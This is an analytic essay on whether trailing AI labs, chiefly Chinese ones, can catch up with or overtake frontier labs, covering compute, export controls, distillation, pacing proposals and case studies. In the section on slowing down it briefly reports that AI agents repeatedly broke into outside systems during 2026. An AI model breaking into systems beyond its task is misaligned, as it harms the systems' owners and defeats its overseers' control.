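The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to match the estimated size of the training run for R1, a model from January 2025. A Chinese lab could still spread small experiments over several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, but it could not train a frontier model that way because the chips in a large run have to exchange results constantly.

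Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That sum would have paid for about 2,400 B300s for a year at the November price. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the company told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027.

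If the time between releases depended only on compute, a doubling of that time would mean Moonshot gets about half its compute from abroad. The true share is probably higher, because more chips don't speed up every part of the work.

A longer interval between major releases also increases the lab's lag. Suppose each major model is three months behind the frontier when it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag averages six months and peaks at nine. With a year between releases, it averages nine months and peaks at 15. Smaller updates like K3.1 Pro would reduce these figures somewhat.

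This forecast is for the worst case. BIS may grant some licences, and it is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Moonshot is trying harder to rent compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. But the threshold applies in Europe too, and a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss.

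Feldgoise and colleagues agree that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies. Z.ai has gone further than most in using Chinese chips and had put more than 50,000 into service by August, according to LatePost. Even if each matched an H100, which is unlikely, they would amount to less than 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, has already missed its November release date. A source told Reuters that the delay was partly to protect the model better against distillation. The new rule may delay it further, until 2027.

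Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If that is true, the chip shortage has pushed Z.ai towards a more efficient model, but leaders with plenty of chips could use the same design in a larger one.

The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones that can no longer rent their chips. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, though the rule may not be the only cause. Besides leaving Chinese labs with less compute, the rule could also give the leading labs more.

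### How fast compute would have to grow

A trailing lab has to add compute faster than a leader that is also growing. The growth it needs each year is

required growth = leader's growth × gap^(1 / number of years)

Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the trailing lab and triples it every year. To match the leader's compute in three years, the trailing lab has to multiply its own by about 6.5 every year. That is 3 to keep pace with the leader, times about 2.15 (the cube root of 10) to close the gap.

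| Years from now | Leader's compute | Trailing lab's compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 90 | 42 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 270 | 270 | 1 |

Moonshot's ARR has grown faster than this, but from a very low base. Growing its compute this fast would be much harder. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had the equivalent of about 174,000 H100s. To grow 6.5-fold in a year, it would need 1.1 million, more than half of what all of China had at the end of 2025.

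The lab may not need as many chips as the leader to catch up. Under the assumptions used earlier, a lab four months behind the frontier with a tenth of the leader's compute is already about 4.4 times as efficient as the leader. If it kept all of that advantage, it could catch up with about 23% of the leader's compute, and its own compute would have to grow about fourfold a year. But part of such an advantage usually comes from copying and distillation, which help less as the lab gets closer to the frontier.

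The required growth in compute falls from 6.5-fold to 4.8-fold a year if the gap is closed over five years instead of three. Five years is the outer limit of Yao Shunyu's forecast for a Chinese company to take first place. The leader's growth rate matters even more. If its compute only doubled each year, 4.3-fold annual growth would be enough to close the gap in three years.

### Labs that are free to buy chips

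Trailing labs outside China, such as Mistral AI in France and Thinking Machines in the United States, can buy or rent the newest Nvidia systems if they have the money. They can spend new income or investment on compute, so reaching the frontier this way is easier for them than for Moonshot.

But a lab would need a lot of money to follow the path in the table. If it started at a tenth of Anthropic's current spending, it would spend $4 billion a year at first. Even if each dollar bought 40% more compute every year, its spending would have to rise to about $18 billion a year after one year and $85 billion a year after two. Investors valued all of Moonshot at only about $50 billion in October.

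These labs would have to persuade investors to pay for frontier-scale compute before they had a frontier model to sell. Lambert argues that in the end only real revenue attracts more investment. A lab that has caught up has an advantage because it can show investors that it already has paying customers. A lab that is still far behind has to raise money on its staff's reputation or the hope of a breakthrough, because companies that want only a cheap, adequate model can already download one.

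Being free to buy chips also doesn't ensure that a lab gets close to the frontier. Thinking Machines can buy them freely, but it began fine-tuning its first model with text generated by one of Moonshot's models.

### Whether cheap rivals shrink the leaders' budgets

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* suggests that catching up could also narrow the compute gap by leaving the leaders with less money to spend. In the week of K3's launch, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. An investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

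OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to justify their spending on chips if they lose customers or have to cut prices to keep them. Both are preparing to list on the stock market, and Axios argues that their valuations depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. K3's launch set off a fall in technology shares, which suggests that some investors took the threat seriously.

But a large share of usage may not bring a large share of income. If open models handled 95% of queries and the leading labs charged 50 times as much for each of the other 5%, the leading labs would still collect about 72% of the revenue. They would earn far less than if they sold every query at the higher price, though many customers would never pay that much for routine work.

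A price war would hurt the trailing labs too. Dina (2026) notes in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that open-weight AI is losing money. The gap in compute narrows only if falling prices cut the leaders' spending by a larger percentage than the trailing labs'. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost only about 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, so near the frontier Moonshot had much less room to undercut its rivals than the 50-fold figure suggests.

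Anthropic was still spending on compute at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the quarter K3 came out. Labs commit to much of their compute spending months or years ahead, so any effect of cheaper rivals would take longer to appear.

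## How leading labs can respond

A lab that comes close to the frontier gives the leaders a reason to react. They can keep their best models to themselves, adopt the follower's methods, or use their own models to speed up research. These responses mostly make overtaking harder. Since the summer of 2026, people at the leading labs have also called for slower AI development, which could make overtaking easier.

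### Keeping the best models back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners on 7 April 2026. The model could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

Ordinary customers could not buy a Claude model about as strong as Mythos Preview until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so other labs had to wait 63 days before they could openly distil from one. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for 105 days. The frontier usually advances 14 ECI points a year, or about four points in 105 days, so a lab that catches up to the public frontier may still be about four points behind a leader's best unreleased model.

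A restriction like this cuts followers off only while no other lab sells a comparable model. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Anthropic's advantage was short-lived, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at cybersecurity and anyone could use it. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview, so a lab that wanted examples of that skill could have collected them from OpenAI instead. To stop this, all the leading labs would have to hold back their models at the same time, and each would be tempted to sell anyway.

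Leading labs need the revenue from selling their best models. At the rate it reached in the third quarter, Anthropic spends more than $6 billion on compute every two months. Older models bring in money too, but a leader that never sold its best ones would find it harder to pay for its chips.

Leading labs can also refuse to serve some customers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies are based, according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025). The ban affects more than distillation, because Anthropic complains that Chinese labs also use American models as tools in their own research. But such bans can be evaded. American agencies allege that Moonshot collected a significant amount of data from Fable 5 despite Anthropic's ban.

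Secrecy may also make it easier for a follower to raise money. Investors compare the follower's models with the ones they can see, so it looks closer to the frontier than it is.

### Running the follower's methods at larger scale

Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of compute, and a trailing lab has 10 but uses them 4.4 times as efficiently, giving it 44 units of effective compute. The trailing lab then invents a method that triples its efficiency. This gives it 132 units and puts it in the lead. If it publishes the method, the leading lab can train a new model with 300 units of effective compute, perhaps finishing three months later.

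Graylin, who argues for narrower export controls, expects most Chinese advances to reach American models quickly because Chinese labs tend to release their models openly. Graylin thinks this could make those labs something like development arms of American companies. The argument is also a good reason to doubt that a lab could stay ahead while sharing its work openly. American companies can also take whole models. For example, the coding company Cursor made its Composer 2 model by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

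If the leader could adopt everything behind the trailing lab's original 4.4-fold advantage, the gap in effective compute would return to ten to one. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the trailing lab's lag would increase from four to 11 months. But the leader could not gain the part that comes from distillation. It may also decide that a 1.2-fold gain, like the one from Attention Residuals, doesn't justify rebuilding its training software. Copying by leaders therefore does little to stop a follower from catching up, but it probably limits any lead based on published methods to a few months.

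### Using AI to do AI research

A better model can write research code, plan experiments and interpret the results. This helps a lab build its next model sooner, and the next model helps even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this feedback would keep progress accelerating without any more staff or chips:

strength of feedback = effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of capability on discoveries × effect of efficiency on capability)

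Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In an invented example, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of new improvements by 0.4%, because researchers can build on it. It also makes models 0.8% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.5%. The total elasticity is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Since this is below 1, efficiency grows by a smaller percentage each year. If models became good enough that each 1% gain in capability raised the rate by 0.9%, the total would be 1.12 and growth would keep speeding up.

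The paper estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would become self-sustaining if each extra ECI point made that research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them puts the gain at about 9% per point. By this estimate, the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, though it has been getting stronger.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI development considerably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. METR's main estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

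Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complex work. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

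The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic apparently thinks rivals could copy some of what it has learned about using AI for research.

### What a near-frontier model gives the follower

Better models may be better at choosing experiments, which should help a lab that can't run many, but a lab with older models would get less of this benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that every three months newer models doubled what a lab could get from the same experimental compute. A lab whose best model was four months behind the leader's would then get about 2.5 times less from that compute, and if it also had a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments, its combined disadvantage would be 25 to 1. The estimate of 9% per ECI point also implies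 a large handicap. If a lab were eight points behind, which was the average gap for open-weight models in early 2026, its weaker research tools would make its work about half as productive as the leader's. Labs can avoid most of this handicap by paying to use a leader's public model, if the leader lets them.

Even with an equally good model, the follower can run fewer copies of it than the leader. Additional copies bring diminishing returns. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that multiplying a lab's research talent by 1,000 would speed up progress only 25-fold if its compute for experiments stayed the same. If returns diminish at a steady rate, ten times as many AI researchers would make progress about 2.9 times as fast. This is close to the square-root rule for compute, under which a lab with ten times the chips does research 3.2 times as fast.

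The follower may not have enough chips to test its AI researchers' ideas either. Suppose a leader can run 90 experiments a week and a follower 12, and each lab's staff can design 20. If AI tools raise that to 100, the leader goes from running 20 experiments a week to 90, while the follower stays at 12. The tools could still help the follower by picking the best 12 of the 100 ideas.

Automating research with AI also takes away one of the trailing labs' few cost advantages. Chinese labs pay their human researchers less than American labs do, but AI researchers run on chips, and the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

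The steady-gap model can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. As before, the leader's research improves its efficiency at a rate of 1.1 a year, the follower's own research improves the follower's efficiency at 0.35 a year, and the copying rate, λ, is 2. Now suppose AI tools double the leader's rate.

| | Follower's lag in know-how | Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's |
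|---|---|---|
| Neither lab has AI tools | 4 months | 32% |
| Tools double both labs' research speed | 4 months | 32% |
| Tools help only the leader | 5 months | 16% |

Even a follower whose own research gained nothing from AI would fall only a month further behind, because most of its progress comes from copying. But if it caught up, it would have nothing left to copy, and its research would run at a sixth of the leader's speed instead of a third. Using AI to speed up research can therefore make overtaking much harder without making the visible gap much wider.

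A faster-moving frontier can make the gap seem to close, because the same gap in capability then amounts to fewer months. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. If the frontier moved 1.9 times as fast in 2026, those 64 days represent as much progress as about 122 days did before, so the gap in capability had hardly changed. If it moved only 1.4 times as fast, the gap had shrunk by about a third. The comparison is rough because METR's figure and the lags come from different indices. Either way, the Chinese labs must have sped up too, whether through their own AI tools or by copying a faster leader.

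In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now reports how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its compute. The same figures from a trailing lab would be a better way to tell whether that lab was getting a similar benefit.

### Forecasts of a lasting lead

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both expect compute to keep American labs ahead. Anthropic's essay, published in May 2026, describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese firms might overtake American ones, but in the scenario itself their models remain slightly weaker, and China gains ground by using them more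 widely.

The essay mainly argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI researchers will tighten this loop. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic has an interest in this because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and the policies it recommends would hold its competitors back. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have profited from the idea of a race with China. The point about compute may still be right, and most of the evidence on efficiency supports it. It is too early to judge the 12-to-24-month forecast because the American rule on remote access to chips took effect only in November.

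*Why America Wins* defends an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%. It assumed that China would pool two-thirds of its share in one national project, while the largest American project would have 15–20% of the world total. It also expected labs to keep learning one another's secrets, which would prevent a large gap in algorithms.

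The AI Futures Project has no models to sell and would prefer both countries to stop racing, but it was defending its own forecast. Much of that forecast also depends on timing. The group thinks China will be in a strong position if AI begins to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s, after China has learned to make its own advanced chips.

Others expect Chinese labs to catch up. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* accepts that China may match the quality of America's individual models, but argues that America will be able to use AI more widely because it has more compute. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, put the gap at two to three months in spring 2026 and argues that any advantage in software is temporary. Yao Shunyu goes further, forecasting that a Chinese company might take first place.

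Predictions of a growing gap haven't done well so far. In July 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) expected the American lead to widen if technical trends continued and export controls increasingly held China back. Chinese labs' lag on the Progress Index shortened instead, though the gap in capability may not have changed much. Graylin's example of GPT-5.5 is also weaker than it looks, because it shows one American lab matching another. A leader can lose its advantage without a lab that has little compute gaining it.

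### Slowing down

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into outside systems, and the heads of several leading labs called for slower development, or "pacing". Parrack asks whether the United States could accept the consequences of running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs use for it, while still deploying AI widely.

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down, because its advantage over China is having nine times as much compute, not a lead of a few months. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that with about 6% of its own. It would then have 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. Parrack adds that hurrying wastes time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their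 models and methods from theft.

Parrack starts from the view that pacing is good for safety, so the essay is about the drawbacks of pacing and is not a neutral comparison. But the steady-gap model supports the main point. A follower whose own research runs at 0.35 a year can pass the leader in know-how only if the leader's rate falls below 0.35, about a third of its normal rate. By the square-root rule, a leader with ten times the follower's research compute could cut its own by 90% before that happened, and a leader with 3.5 times as much could cut its own by about 70%. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in know-how after about seven months, though it would still have fewer chips.

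Some proposals could go beyond these limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring American labs to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they would have to publish. A leader with 100 units of compute would have at most 5 left for everything else. The trailing lab in the earlier example spends 8 of its 10 units on R&D, so if it were in a country without such a rule, it would have more compute for improving its models than the leader.

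Another option in the same essay would let labs automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The frontier usually gains about 10.5 ECI points in nine months, so a foreign lab eight points behind could automate its research with better models than the leaders were allowed to use.

Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This argument is good for labs that mostly copy, but less convincing for labs that do a lot of their own research, which are also the most likely to overtake. Lifland and colleagues do present the percentages as examples, and want the government to adjust them as it measures how fast capabilities are growing.

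Parrack raises three objections to the claim that pacing is affordable:

- **China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** With the AI Futures Project's shares, the largest American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as a Chinese national one. By the square-root rule, it would do research 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, which leaves little room to slow down. So far, Chinese labs mostly compete with one another.
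- **Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** The compute advantage would then shrink while the leaders were holding back.
- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Estimates of Kimi K3's lag ranged from five weeks to six months, so a leader that tried to stay just two months ahead might not notice that a rival had passed it.

A leader can allow for such mistakes by slowing down less. Parrack suggests that the United States could, for example, spend twice as much on research as China. By the square-root rule, the United States would still move about 1.4 times as fast.

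Staff at the leading labs have proposed several kinds of limit. In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. A lab would not go below each limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

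A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed shared measures but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so labs could stay within the limit and put more compute into that instead.

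Under such an agreement, trailing labs could catch up while the leaders waited at each limit, but those that had signed would have to stop there too. Several labs would then be level when the next stage began, and the ones with the most compute would probably reach the next limit first. Only a lab outside the agreement could overtake the leaders while they waited.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit to stop AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that he also supports three bills to restrain China's AI development. Together, these measures would slow the leaders while denying followers the chips they need to take advantage of the slowdown. China has little reason to agree to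 this. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. A deal that China accepted might therefore have to let its labs catch up.

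## Comparing with labs and firms that have tried

If catching up makes overtaking easier, some firms that caught up should have gone on to lead. There are only a few cases in AI so far, and they are recent. In an older case, a memory chip firm that started about four years behind led its industry for three decades.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek came close to the frontier twice in two months. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's tests for the early scaling era, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. By then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 was 12 points behind on the tests for the reasoning era, whereas Meta's Llama 2 had been 36 points behind in the previous era.

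DeepSeek had far fewer resources than OpenAI. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, written soon after R1 came out, puts DeepSeek's staff at 100 to 150 engineers. R1 is estimated to have used a tenth of o1's training compute. The only figure for DeepSeek's total compute is an unconfirmed report of about 50,000 H100s, which would have been about an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

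Second Thoughts cites an estimate that turning V3 into R1 cost DeepSeek at most about $10 million, and guesses that OpenAI spent at least ten times as much on o1. R1 was cheaper partly because OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, while DeepSeek probably started in earnest only after OpenAI announced o1. The first reasoning models also needed fairly little training, so a follower could match them without many chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would soon pass, because the next models of this kind would need much more compute.

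R1 may also have looked closer to the frontier than it was. The researcher Dan Hendrycks thought nearly all the leading labs already had an unreleased model as good as o1.

DeepSeek's next flagship, V4, came out in April 2026, and its results fit Amodei's prediction. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says it feels further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that V4 was eight months behind and about as capable as GPT-5.

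The estimates differ mainly because of the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI added tests that developers could not easily prepare for, as this selection shows:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
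| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs into other languages, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

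A shortage of compute probably explains part of the lag. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations. That is 2.4 times the estimate for R1, which came out 15 months earlier. If training compute at the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it grew about 7.5-fold over the same period. DeepSeek would then have had to improve its efficiency about three times as much as the leaders did to stay as close to them as before. This calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which has used a growing share of compute.

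DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also says Chinese AI is behind mainly because of limited computing power, not a lack of talent, and he puts the gap with US AI at six to 18 months (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). A founder would prefer that explanation, but his estimate is less flattering than the one in DeepSeek's own paper.

DeepSeek may not have fallen back at all. CAISI finds that American models have tended to lead Chinese ones by about eight months, so V4 was where a typical Chinese flagship would be. Similarly, Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new open-weight model prompts talk that the gap is closing every four to six months, yet the gap was still about six months in February 2026. R1 may have been an unusually well-timed release from a lab whose real position changed little.

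In July 2026, DeepSeek improved the smaller version of V4 by fine-tuning alone, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that this version then beat the larger one on independent tests. But DeepSeek was still short of chips in November, when it limited free use of its chatbot. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), on how Chinese labs keep growing while short of compute, says that several of them turned to applications as their models improved more slowly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months.

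Catching up brought DeepSeek worldwide attention, and other labs adopted its methods, but it did not bring DeepSeek enough chips to keep pace with the leaders' training runs. This is evidence against the staging argument for labs that can't freely buy compute, though it is weaker evidence against it for labs that can.

### Anthropic's rise

Anthropic is the clearest case of an AI lab that started behind with fewer resources and later led. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Its first model to match GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, came out in March 2024, a year after GPT-4.

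Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers could use, in H100-equivalents:

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold |
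| xAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1-fold |

OpenAI therefore had about 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times as much a year later. For Google DeepMind, the ratio fell from 2 to 1.3. These figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) warns that those for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. But even dividing the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for OpenAI by the bottom of its range for Anthropic gives a ratio of only 3.3.

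Measured by spending, the gap looks somewhat larger. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, while Anthropic spent $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion. OpenAI therefore spent 2.7 times as much as Anthropic in 2024 and 2.4 times as much in 2025, and Anthropic spent in 2025 what OpenAI had spent the year before. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic rents many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which cost less than Nvidia's.

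The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute was probably widest in 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts. If its spending on compute also tripled that year, OpenAI had spent about $2.3 billion in 2023, or about five times as much as Anthropic. This rough estimate suggests that the gap was well under tenfold even then.

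By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion over the whole year. Allowing for growth in OpenAI's spending during the year, the ratio of its spending to Anthropic's had fallen to around 1.3 or 1.4.

OpenAI saw its larger computing capacity as a decisive advantage. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, describes a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", in which OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies largely on OpenAI's figure, which OpenAI had a reason to understate. If that figure was too low, the real gap was smaller.

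Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in mid-July, early August and late October 2026. The lab stayed in front even after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although no single Claude model led for long.

All these scores come from one company's tests. Epoch AI's index offers some support. In July, scaling01 found that Anthropic's scores on it were rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 14 for OpenAI. But Anthropic could be improving faster without being ahead, so it is still uncertain whether it meets the strict definition of overtaking, which requires first place on two broad indices.

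Anthropic got ahead by specialising in programming. SemiAnalysis writes that in the reasoning era, OpenAI and Google competed for the top of the leaderboards while Anthropic was making Claude the default tool for programming. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to the general public in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November, and most experts say the agentic era began with its release. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, but Opus 4.5 was more reliable in practice, and Anthropic had built better software around it.

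Anthropic's revenue and compute then grew. In 2025 it had $4.5 billion in revenue, less than it spent on compute, so investors had to cover the difference and all its other costs. By August 2026, it had nearly caught up with OpenAI in revenue, and the two together were earning at an annual rate of $105 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Anthropic had also agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX, with chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute it had at the end of 2025.

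This sequence is close to what the staging argument predicts. A lab drew near the frontier, used what it had built to lead in one valuable field, and turned the income into compute and a broader lead. The sequence also fits the model in which level rivals have an even or nearly even chance of making the next advance. OpenAI spent about twice as much as Anthropic on R&D compute in 2025, which under the square-root rule gave Anthropic about a 41% chance of making the next advance, compared with 24% for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute.

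But Anthropic isn't evidence that a lab can overtake a rival that has ten times its compute. When it took the lead, it needed to be only about 1.5 times as efficient as OpenAI. It could also rent as many of the newest chips as it could pay for, and it had raised large sums before it had a frontier model, partly on the reputation of its founders.

### Labs with plenty of compute

At the end of 2024, xAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI lab had roughly equal compute, between 200,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents each. Less than two years later, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a group that didn't include xAI or Meta.

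Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it caught up quickly. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 rented H100s in 2024 and had 100,000 chips running in its own Colossus data centre by that September. In July 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first among all models, but OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it four weeks later. Ho thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, in which case xAI reached the frontier largely by using more compute.

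SpaceX has since bought xAI, and it now rents some of the chips to competitors. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the first Colossus data centre and part of the second. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for another 110,000 chips from October 2026. A lab that uses compute well can therefore rent more from one that has fallen behind, if it has the money and export rules allow it.

Meta fell back from a stronger position. Its Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,000 H100s with about twice as many operations as GPT-4, was only 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024. Meta then built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. It trained its largest disclosed model of 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 of them but never released it. SemiAnalysis blames another Llama 4 model, Maverick, for ending the momentum R1 had given open-weight models.

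Poor organisation may have been one cause. Second Thoughts quotes an anonymous post, allegedly by a Meta employee, that describes engineers rushing to take apart DeepSeek's models and copy whatever they could, while managers worried about justifying the AI group's cost. The writer complains that many people had joined the group for prestige, and that dozens of its leaders each earned more than the $5.5 million that DeepSeek reported as the cost of training V3. An anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but The Information also reported that Meta had set up several teams to study DeepSeek.

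Meta responded by spending more. It paid $15 billion in a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, hired researchers from its rivals, and promised its lab more compute per researcher than any other lab. Even so, according to Lambert, the open-weight models people discussed had once nearly always been Meta's, but by February 2026 they all came from China.

DeepSeek overtook Meta, and if the report of 50,000 H100s is right, it did so with about a fifth of the compute that Meta's lab had at the end of 2024. A lab can therefore pass a rival that has several times its compute and stay ahead. But Meta was not at the frontier, and DeepSeek passed it partly because Meta used its compute badly. A trailing lab could overtake the leaders in the same way only if all of them made such mistakes at once.

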